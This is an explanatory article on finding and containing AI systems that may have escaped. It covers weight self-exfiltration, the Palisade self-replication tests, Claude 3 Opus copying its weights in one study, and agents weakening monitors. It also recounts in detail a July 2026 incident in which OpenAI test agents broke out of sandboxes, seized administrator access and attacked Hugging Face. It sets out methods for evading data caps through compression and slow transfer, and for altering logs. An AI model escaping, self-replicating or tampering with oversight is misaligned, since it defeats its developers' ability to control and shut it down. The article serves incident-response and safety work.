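# Containing an AI system that may have escaped when hidden copies cannot be ruled out

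## What counts as an escape, a copy and a hidden copy

Containing an escaped AI system means stopping it from acting or spreading once it has, or may have, got beyond its developer's control. The field takes most of its procedures from computer security, where responders have decades of practice with intruders and self-copying programs. An AI escape differs because responders are looking for a trained model, which is a file, and a copy works as well as the original.

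Suppose a developer has ended every process it knows about for an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning that the system may pursue aims its developers and users did not intend. The developer can't rule out a remaining copy using its own monitoring, because that monitoring covers only the machines it already watches.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *but have the weights left the server*, called on OpenAI to convince independent experts that no copy of the model was running on somebody else's computer. Its writer did not think such a copy was very likely, but wanted this demonstration after every incident of this kind. One commenter thought the request was irrelevant because OpenAI had disclosed nothing to suggest that the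 model itself had left the company. The two positions are compatible, because finding no sign of a copy is evidence against one only if somebody looked where a copy would have left signs.

### Storing a model and running it

For an AI system to escape, its weights would have to leave. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. An instance is one running process of a model. Many instances can run from the same weights, and ending all of them does not change the file. Compute here means the hardware, mainly specialised chips called accelerators.

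Storing a copy of a model takes little hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model with about one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file) takes up about one trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on a single drive of the sort people buy for a home computer. At two bytes per parameter, the file is about 2 TB. Rounding the numbers to half a byte each reduces it to about 500 gigabytes (GB), usually with some loss of quality.

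Running the model at a useful speed requires much faster memory than a drive provides. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the hardware has to read the parameters it needs from memory. If the model uses all of its parameters every time, the hardware reads 1 TB per token. A fast drive delivers perhaps 10 GB a second, so a machine working straight from the drive would need about 100 seconds per token, or about 17 hours for a page of 600 tokens. Accelerators have far faster memory, but each chip holds only about 80 to 300 GB, so the weights alone fill between four and thirteen chips. Eight chips that each read 4 TB a second can read all the weights in about a thirtieth of a second.

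These figures are rough, and many large models would run faster because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model uses a twentieth of them, the slow machine in the example needs about 5 seconds per token, which is too slow for conversation but might be tolerable for a task that nobody is waiting on. The claim that a model needs a group of accelerators is therefore about running at a useful speed. Responders can treat it as a good guide to where a capable running copy would have to be, but it doesn't prove that no copy is running elsewhere.

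### Breaking out and getting away

People use both "escape" and "rogue AI" for several different events. "Rogue AI" is the usual name for an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, an essay published in October, Sourbut (2026) worries that without clearer terms people will overreact to some incidents and underreact to others. He names four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's computers by technical means or trickery, as human criminals do every day. Sourbut says AI systems have already done both breaking in and breaking out, and he uses the Hugging Face attack as his running example. He calls full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

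The line between breaking out and full escape is easiest to see from where the weights are. A commenter on the LessWrong post describes the usual arrangement for an AI agent, which spreads the work over what are almost surely separate computers:

- The inference server runs the model, so it is the one that needs the weights.
- The scaffold server keeps the agent going. It passes text to the model, reads the reply and carries out the actions that the reply calls for.
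- The execution server is where the agent's own code runs.

An agent that breaks out of the execution server has reached a network it was not supposed to reach, but its weights remain on the inference server. If the developer stops serving the model, the agent stops too, wherever its code has spread. In self-exfiltration, an AI system copies its own weights to a computer its developer does not control. This is the plainest case of a full escape, and afterwards the developer can no longer shut down every instance.

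Insider infiltration is similar to what earlier writing calls a rogue internal deployment. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* uses the term for an AI running inside the company's own data centre with the control measures disabled. It argues that this can be substantially worse than self-exfiltration, because the AI might have much more compute there and could interfere with important work at the company. A hidden copy may therefore never have left the developer's network, and a search that starts at the network's edge can miss it.

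Some experts object to the vocabulary. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the OpenAI agent had not gone rogue, because it did what it was asked to do in the test, though it cheated to do so. He may well be right about the motive, and motive affects how hard a system would resist removal, but knowing it helps responders very little in finding the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could also cause a loss of control deliberately, by releasing a highly agentic system. Responders face the same search problem whether a model, a thief or an employee put the file on an outside machine.

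### Loss of control

Official documents mostly use the term "loss of control", and its definition determines how drastic a response anyone will consider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for scenarios where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The Singapore document uses a different threshold, "no clear path to regaining control", and explicitly includes people passively handing over control. Other writers use the term much more loosely. For example, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies it to the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which is publicly known to have left a system running that its developer could not stop.

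The strict definition is hard to apply to a suspected hidden copy. A hidden copy is a copy of the weights, running or stored, whose existence or location the responders do not know. If it is running and doing harm, and finding it would be extremely expensive, the definition applies. If it is a file on a drive, the definition doesn't apply until someone or something starts it, because no system is operating. Responders would therefore have to do much of the search before they could tell which kind of incident they had.

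Expert opinion on how likely any of this is varies greatly, according to the Safety Report, published in February 2026. The report found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It added that a system would also need a propensity to use those capabilities to escape human control, which misalignment makes more likely. The summer's incidents came after that judgement. Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, takes them into account in a series of lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. The lectures warn that a large group of AI models beyond human control might attempt to bring down a government as early as 2027, and that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds.

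### What a stopped system can leave behind

Four kinds of thing might outlast a shutdown. Only two of them are copies, and each gives itself away differently.

| What remains | A copy of the weights? | What gives it away | Where a search has to look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A running copy | Yes | Busy chips, electricity use, network traffic, a bill that someone is paying | Data centres, cloud accounts, records of chip use |
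| A dormant copy, stored and not running | Yes | Only the file itself | Drives, backups and online storage |
| A smaller model trained on the original's outputs | No | Its behaviour, and traces of the training | Records of training runs and of bulk requests to the original |
| Notes, accounts or programs for later instances | No | Text, logins, tasks set to run later | Logs of what the agents did, and every account or page they touched |

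The word "copy" has no sharp boundary. A version of the file with its numbers rounded, or one that somebody has trained a little further, does nearly everything the original did and ought to count. But the simplest search would miss it because it finds only files that match the original byte for byte. In this search, software computes a short fingerprint of the known file and looks for the same fingerprint elsewhere. A match is strong evidence that a copy is there, while a clean result rules out only exact copies on the machines searched.

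Dormant copies are hard to find with almost any method, because most of what responders can monitor is activity. A running trillion-parameter model occupies hardware that somebody owns and pays for, and the owner may eventually notice. A dormant copy is a terabyte of data on a drive. It costs little to store and sends no traffic, so responders need access to the drive to find it.

A smaller model trained to imitate the original falls outside the definition because its weights are different. Developers routinely train small models to imitate the answers of large ones, a process called distillation. A distilled model with 10 billion parameters, at one byte each, is a 10 GB file that a single graphics card can run. It would be less capable than the original. Whether it would share the original's aims depends on what it picked up from the original's outputs, and there is no general rule for that.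 Such a model could remain after every copy of the original's weights had been removed, so a response that promises only to remove copies does not cover it.

There is evidence for the last kind. Scientific American reports on tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access and recorded what they did with it. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI identified 19 actions, in 10 runs, that went outside the scope of the test. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The out-of-scope actions included leaving behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. This doesn't show that any later agent did reuse them, or that the first agents meant them to. But no agent had to break out of its sandbox to leave them, so confirming that the sandbox held would not have ruled this out. Messages can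 also outlast a run. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, researchers found roughly 18,000 messages from OpenAI agents on an obscure German wiki page.

Another comment on the LessWrong post suggests that the weights might stay put while the harness leaves. The harness is the program around a model that keeps its place in a task and carries out its actions. A harness on an outside machine, with valid login credentials, could in principle keep calling the model on the developer's own servers. This is a commenter's speculation, and nobody has reported a case. If it did happen, a search for weights outside the developer's servers would find nothing while the system kept working. Stopping it would be much easier than hunting for a file, because the developer can cancel the credentials or stop serving the model, and the harness could then no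 longer call it. The notes and accounts would still matter if the developer later started the same model again.

### The order of response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into five stages, in an order that closely follows the standard US guidance on computer security incidents. Detection is noticing signs of trouble. Verification establishes whether the signs are real and what they mean. Containment stops the system from acting or spreading, even if copies remain. Neutralization removes or permanently disables the copies so that responders can lift the containment. Recovery repairs the damage from both the incident and the response. The response can do more damage than the incident, since Gruetzemacher's containment measures range from isolating a single system to shutting down power grids.

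Containment targets what a system needs to operate, above all data centres, networks and electricity. Gruetzemacher states that the system may survive containment, and that lifting it too early "essentially resets the clock". If responders disconnect a group of data centres from the internet with a copy inside, the copy can no longer reach anything beyond those buildings, and the responders can confirm this by checking the connections. But the hospitals and businesses that depend on those data centres will want them back. If the responders reconnect them before finding the copy, it regains the access it had before.

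Containment and neutralization therefore need different evidence. Responders can check containment by inspecting a known set of cables, switches and machines. To establish neutralization, they have to show that no copy remains, and the places to search may include some that nobody has listed. Neutralization can also fail without any sign, because a dormant copy that responders missed looks the same from outside as no copy.

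How hard it is to neutralize an AI system depends on how control was lost. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, from adversarial loss, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental case, switching off whatever let the systems coordinate may be enough. He expects that an adversarial system would probably prepare for removal by storing dormant copies beforehand or by deceiving and persuading the people who come to remove it. He cites experiments in which models deceived their overseers or resisted shutdown. These support the general worry about motive, but they don't show that a current system could keep a working copy of itself hidden through a serious search, whether on outside machines or in the developer's own data centre.

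Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his scope and holds that response should still function where they work badly, which looks too optimistic for hidden copies. The claim is plausible for containment, because responders can disconnect a network without knowing exactly what is on it. It is much less plausible for neutralization, because responders can't tell whether they have finished without verification. He also says that each step of an adversarial response should stay in force until verification is complete.

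His paper supports two different answers about what must happen before life returns to normal. He writes that the system must be completely neutralized before anyone rolls back containment, and that one "surefire" way to be safe without neutralizing it is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely. He thinks replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but doubts that anyone would do so short of a near-existential disaster. However, he also writes that containment alone is enough to pursue recovery, and that recovery would just be easier and less painful with the system gone.

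Some argue that a response cannot end until it has ruled out every remaining copy, while others argue that it only has to keep any surviving copy from doing serious harm.

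## Working out whether a copy could have got out

Both sides of that argument need some idea of how likely it is that a copy exists. Responders usually can't observe this directly, but they can break it into four questions that an investigator can work on:

1. Could this system copy itself?
2. Did it have a route out?
3. Could that much data have left in the time available?
4. Would the records show it?

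If the answer to the second or third question is a firm no, the weights almost certainly stayed where they were. A no to the first is weaker evidence, because a person could have copied the file. The answer to the fourth determines how much can be concluded from finding no signs of a transfer.

### Whether the system could copy itself

A language model normally can't read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, so it can't copy itself the way a program copies a file. But in an agent, software turns the model's output into actions. If those actions can reach the weights file, the agent can copy it and start a new instance. Copying the file is simple, but getting into another machine and running the model there is hard.

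Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The group connected a host machine to a target machine running a deliberately vulnerable web application. It gave the agent one prompt, which was to break into the target and set up a working copy of a model there, together with its harness. Nobody helped the agent during a run, and a run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

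The Qwen models in the test are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and they copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy those of the largest Qwen model, a file of about 119 GB.

| Model doing the copying | Runs, without refusals | Weights reached the target | Working copy |
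| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 (19%) | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 (13%) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 (56%) | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 8 (22%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 (86%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |

GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of 36 runs, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did.

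Most reports of the experiment give the figure for working copies (the last column), but the figure for transferred weights (the column before it) matters more to somebody looking for hidden copies. Opus 4.5 put the weights on the target in 32 runs but got a working copy in only six. In the other 26, the file was on a machine where it should not have been, but no working model resulted, which is roughly what a dormant copy looks like. An investigator who used the 16% rate for working copies as the chance that a file had reached the target would greatly underestimate that chance.

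The percentages also leave out runs where the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, but the refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers worded the task. The samples are small too. Nine successes in 47 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 33%.

A successful copy could make another. In the tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the second step in such a chain worked in 9% of runs and the third in 6%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, starting from a single prompt. So if one copy got out, responders can't assume there is still only one.

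Air and colleagues acknowledge that their test was easy in several ways. Each target had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and the prompt named the target. The targets also had accelerators able to run the model, which few internet-facing servers have, though a copy can be stored without them. The researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are suitable, reachable and vulnerable, which they did not test.

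Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside expert in offensive security, who made the same criticism more bluntly and compared the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought the results might look far less scary in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. He also said that sending 100 GB through such a network for every new machine would be very noticeable.

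He is surely right about the test networks. The point about noise is good at the edge of a network, where a very large outgoing transfer is unusual. It is weaker inside an AI developer's own data centre, where staff routinely move weights between machines. It also assumes that somebody acts on the noise. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that an internal team at OpenAI saw an early sign of the summer's agent activity in May and did nothing about it.

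The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the component skills separately with a set of tests called RepliBench, which covers obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, deploying them on new hardware and persisting there. The tests run in a sandbox and, where possible, use simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. According to Air and colleagues' summary of AISI's results, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

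Component tests are most informative when a model fails them. If it can't do a step that every route to replication requires, it can't replicate. Passing them is weaker evidence that a model can replicate, because it has to complete the steps one after another. A model that manages each of five necessary steps 60% of the time, independently, completes all five only about 8% of the time. But an agent that can retry will do better, and the Palisade runs show that recent models can complete the steps in sequence.

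Neither set of tests measures whether a system would try to copy itself. The Decoder made this point about the Palisade experiment, whose prompt ordered the agent to replicate. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. In an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate without that training was 0.5%. I read this as a reason for investigators to look closely at what the system had been told about its future, rather than apply one general estimate of how likely systems are to try.

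The newest Claude and GPT models in the Palisade test came out in February and March 2026. The success rate within the Claude Opus line rose from 6% to 81% in about nine months, so investigators should assume that a frontier agent trained since then could do the copying if it reached the file. Green notes that OpenAI's alignment team has since published evidence that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, planted text that tells a model to spread it, though nobody has yet seen one in the wild. These injections carry no weights, so a search for model files would not find them.

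### Whether it had a route out

To copy its weights out, the agent needs access to the weights file, a connection from there to the outside, and somewhere to put the copy. Breaking out of the test environment doesn't by itself give it access to the file. Investigators have to list every machine that held the weights during the period, including storage and backups, and compare that list with every machine the agent could reach, including through any login details it obtained.

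US government guidance covers the same topic with a focus on prevention. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a voluntary document from the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). It advises developers to map and restrict the channels through which an agent could communicate or persist, especially those for copying weights or running a model unmonitored. It also recommends a strict allowlist of addresses an agent may contact, and a monitored gateway for whatever network access it needs.

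A developer that followed this advice has one place to check instead of hundreds. But the gateway is software with flaws, and at OpenAI the only permitted outlet became the route out. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A network diagram with no path to the internet is therefore weak evidence on its own that a copy could not have got out, because it shows what the designers intended.

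How confidently investigators can rule out an escape depends on the kind of route. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* contrasts the OpenAI case, which involved a previously unknown vulnerability, with Anthropic's, which involved a misconfigured test environment. Investigators can find a misconfiguration afterwards if somebody kept the settings, but they can't check for a vulnerability that nobody knows about. Knowing of no route should therefore lower the probability of an escape, but not to zero. Escape is easiest to rule out when the machine has no physical connection to anything outside the room, because somebody can go and inspect it.

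Even then, a person could carry the weights out on a drive. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls to protect weights from organised cybercrime and insiders, covering 31 types of attack that RAND's researchers rate as highly feasible. They think a developer could put the controls in place within six to 12 months. The framework is designed to stop human thieves, but an AI agent that persuaded or deceived an employee would use some of the same routes.

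### How much data could have left

The size of the file is the responders' main advantage here. A 1.05 TB file, about the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, is 8.4 trillion bits, because a byte is eight bits. Network speeds are measured in bits per second, so sending the file takes about 2.3 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second and about 9.7 days at 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second.

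| What leaves | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full file, 1.05 TB | 2.3 hours | 23 hours | 9.7 days |
| A version half the size, 525 GB | 1.2 hours | 12 hours | 4.9 days |
| The Qwen file in the Palisade test, 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours | 1.1 days |
| A small distilled model, 10 GB | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |

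These times assume that the transfer uses the whole connection without interruption. The slowest link sets the speed, and that may be at the receiving end. If an agent had outside access for 40 minutes over a 1 gigabit connection, at most 300 GB could have left, so the full file did not get out. If it had access for a month, the times in the table do not rule out any of the transfers.

If outgoing data is subject to a daily limit, investigators can multiply that limit by the number of days and compare the result with the size of the system's file. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, gives the principle that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. Without a limit, investigators have to argue about how clever the system was.

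Suppose outbound data is limited to 10 GB a day and the agent could have reached the weights for 30 days. At most 300 GB could have been sent out in that time. Sending the full 1.05 TB file would have taken 105 days, so a full copy could not have got out, provided that the limit worked and covered every connection.

Compression weakens this conclusion. A version stored at half the size (525 GB) still doesn't fit into 300 GB, but one at a quarter of the size (about 263 GB) does. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) says compression makes theft more feasible and looks at defences, including making weights harder to compress. Investigators therefore have to compare the total with the size of the smallest version that would still be a concern. Identifying that version takes some judgement, because heavy rounding reduces the model's quality.

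By sending data slowly, an agent can avoid setting off an alarm that looks for sudden bursts of traffic, but it can't get around a cap on the total. A cap on speed alone is much weaker than it sounds, because the total keeps growing. At 10 megabits per second, an agent could send about 6.5 TB in 60 days, enough for six full copies. The total should be counted from when the agent could first have reached the weights, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem.

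Setting a low limit is also hard when a model has many users. If a popular model writes a trillion tokens a day at about four bytes each, it sends out 4 TB of legitimate text daily, almost four times the size of the file. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that because text compresses well and weights generally don't, developers could compress the text and set a stricter limit without cutting off their users. It also suggests that the most capable models might answer only short, bit-limited questions from a less capable model, which would write the full replies. A low limit should be much easier to keep to while a model is still in internal testing.

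*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defences, and also suggests limiting transfers between components inside the data centre. The internal limits would help with a copy that never left the developer's network, which upload limits would not detect.

Developers have taken up the idea, at least in principle. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites Anthropic in 2025 alongside earlier proposals by outside researchers. The October 2026 guidance on network access recommends controlling where data may go but gives no figure for how much may leave. An outsider checking a developer's claim that nothing escaped would need to know the size of the limit, the connections it covered and the dates it was in force, not just that a limit existed.

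A limit on outbound data does not cover a drive that somebody carries out of the building, or a transfer that the developer exempted, such as a routine delivery of weights to a cloud provider. A limit that rules out a one-terabyte transfer also does not rule out the transfer of a 10 GB distilled model or a page of notes.

### Whether the records would show it

If the developer's logs show no large transfer, that is good evidence that no copy got out, provided the agent never had any way to change those logs. If it had administrator rights on the machine that kept them, it could have deleted or edited entries, so investigators could see a clean log even if a copy had left. As long as they can't exclude such tampering, they can't use the log to rule out an escape, even if they don't believe the agent tampered with it.

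In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga writes that agents have weakened their own monitors. He recommends keeping records out of an agent's reach and treating its account of its own actions as a claim rather than evidence. This advice is hard to disagree with, though his firm has an interest in companies taking it. He also points out that any system an agent contacts keeps its own log, which the agent did not write.

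Other independent records include a network provider's count of outgoing data, a cloud company's bill, and logs on a separate machine whose login details the agent never had. These are mainly useful for checking the developer's own logs. If those logs show 40 GB leaving a cluster in a week and the provider's meter shows 900 GB, the difference needs explaining, even though neither record identifies the data. If the two agree, an agent could have hidden a transfer only by altering records in both organisations, which is much less likely than altering one.

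Developers can also place canaries, which are decoy files or logins that no legitimate task would touch. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists them among the methods the agencies suggest for detecting an agent that has gone outside its bounds. If something touched a canary stored beside the weights, that would be evidence that it had reached the weights file, which network totals can't provide. The agencies also want developers to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, and to preserve the weights and environments as far as an investigation needs them. During an hour without monitoring, anything could have left, up to the amount of data the connection could carry in that time.

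How long records are kept also matters. The TechRadar article says that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. If a provider keeps its traffic records for 30 days and the problem emerges on day 72, the records for the first 42 days are gone, and no later investigation can recover a bound for that period.

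Copying is fast compared with detection. Air and colleagues report that each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. They agree with O'Reilly that large transfers and unusual chip use can in principle be observed, but note that both are common where people work on AI.

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, Verma (2026) argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock systems down after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and nobody can contain or control what they can't see. The three long delays are consistent with this, although only the first is plainly a failure to detect. The other two may partly reflect how long companies took to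 confirm what they knew and tell anyone.

Official standards for this kind of evidence are not yet available. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from November, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, this work could lead to new log-management guidance that covers forensic evidence from AI systems. For now, the evidence an investigator finds depends largely on what each developer chose to record.

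### A starting probability

An investigator can combine the answers into a rough number. The inputs below are invented for a bad case, in which an agent had administrator rights on a cluster that stored its own weights, the logs show that it looked for the weights file, and it could have edited those logs. Each input assumes that the answer to every earlier question was yes.

- The agent was able to make a copy: 90%.
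- It had a route out: 80%.
- A complete copy could have left in the time available: 70%.
- It tried and succeeded: 50%.

Multiplying these gives about 25%, so a copy would have left in about 252 of 1,000 incidents like this one.

The records show no transfer, but the agent could have edited them. We assume they would look clean in all 748 incidents without a copy and in three quarters (189) of the 252 with one. A copy therefore got out in 189 of the 937 incidents with clean records, or about 20%.

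Better records would make this probability much lower. If independent logs missed a transfer only 5% of the time, about 13 of the 252 escapes would go unrecorded, and the probability would be under 2%. The guess about whether the agent tried and succeeded matters just as much. If that guess were 5% instead of 50%, with the original poor records, the probability would also be about 2%. That guess has the least evidence behind it, so two careful investigators could easily differ by a factor of ten.

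The 20% figure is a convenient starting point for calculating how much a search would add, not an estimate for any real incident. It describes a case with a capable agent, signs of an attempt and records that nobody can fully trust.

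## Stopping the system inside the developer's own computers

Narrowing down that probability can take weeks, and a running system can do a lot in that time. Responders therefore first stop whatever they can find on the developer's machines, before they know whether a copy got out.

### The first measures

The first step is to halt the model's instances on the inference servers. The model may be running in other tests, in further training or in a researcher's own project, as well as in the test where the trouble appeared, so responders need a list of every place that runs it. The measure fails if the list is incomplete. The developer loses work when the instances stop, and any customers using the model lose service.

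Next, responders cut the connections to the outside, so that no more data can leave and no outside program can call the model. Blocking all outgoing traffic is safer than blocking only the addresses the agents are known to have used, because responders rarely know every route. But a full block also stops legitimate work that needs the network, so people press for exceptions, and each exception gives the agents a possible way out.

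Responders then revoke passwords and access keys, which an agent could otherwise use to get back in. Deleting the accounts an agent created does little good if the agent also has the server's signing key, the secret the server uses to issue credentials, because it can then issue itself new ones. Responders have to replace the signing key and cancel every credential issued with it, which will break some legitimate services.

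Responders save the evidence by copying disks, memory and logs before anyone wipes or restarts a machine. They use these copies to list the other machines the agent could have reached, and the storage that holds the weights should be near the top of that list. They also have to warn the owners of any outside systems the agent touched, because those owners can cancel their own credentials and read their own logs, which the developer cannot do for them.

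### Stopping fast or keeping the evidence

These steps interfere with each other. Ending a process discards its memory, which may contain the only record of where the agent was sending data. Wiping a server removes the notes and programs that agents left on it. Security teams sometimes let a human intruder continue for a while to see where else the intruder has been. That delay is hard to justify when an agent could take the weights, because at 1 gigabit per second it could send out the 1.05 TB file in the earlier example in 2.3 hours.

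Much of the conflict goes away if responders cut the connections first and then pause the machines instead of switching them off. A paused machine can't act, but responders can still copy its memory. Doing this properly on hundreds of machines takes time and staff. A full copy of an inference server also includes the weights, so responders have to guard it like any other copy of the model. Otherwise the investigation adds to the places where the model could be.

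### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. The two main accounts both date from 26 August. OpenAI's technical report gives a dated record of what the agents and the responders did. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written.

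OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could install software through an internal server running Artifactory, and they used that server to communicate with each other and to escape their sandboxes. METR found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board on the server, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

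| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the Artifactory server. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic crashed the server. OpenAI found the intrusion, took the server offline, kept its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt server. |
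| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI cluster. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. |
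| 20–21 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, cut most outside connections and disclosed the incident. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives, then found one more version still running. |

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and put a clean server in place. About 47 hours after that server came online, agents used it to reach the internet through a different flaw. The response had looked reasonable, but responders had closed only the route they knew about and let the same models back in, so the models could look for another.

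Agents also set up a new message board. According to OpenAI, they came from the research model, whose training had overlapped with the use of an earlier board. OpenAI's later review found that training had rewarded some agents for using such improvised channels. Rebuilding a server erases its messages but doesn't remove any habit stored in the model's weights.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model at OpenAI regained administrator access using key material and code that earlier agents had left on the server. The AI Security Institute's tests had shown only that agents leave such things behind, not that later agents use them. Removing every copy of the first model would not have prevented the later agents from regaining access.

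OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the leading agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's alert came six days later and was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI.

Responders then connected the two through files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. If responders had deleted the files, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done.

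The second response went much further than the first, although five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. During that time agents read 956 passwords and keys from a store of secrets in OpenAI's cloud. In the early hours of 20 July, responders ended six processes that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They blocked ExploitGym altogether, at first cut off all outgoing traffic from the research sandboxes, and removed Artifactory from that environment. They also began rebuilding the compromised cluster.

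OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. By 23 July, staff reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down and the weights were locked. OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) that was still running with little traffic.

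That last date may be the most useful fact in the report for anyone worried about hidden copies. OpenAI had full access to its own machines, every reason to be thorough and help from outside security experts, but it still missed a running checkpoint of the model for six days after the model family was reported shut down. The checkpoint apparently did too little to stand out, and nothing suggests that it was hiding. A stored copy would show even less activity.

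Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. It probably would have, but staff also received the alert of 27 June, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Under a new rule that addresses this problem more directly, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

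### Whether weights left, and how much the agents controlled

Neither investigation settles whether any weights left OpenAI. OpenAI does not address the question in its technical report. METR could not have settled it, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise from its investigation.

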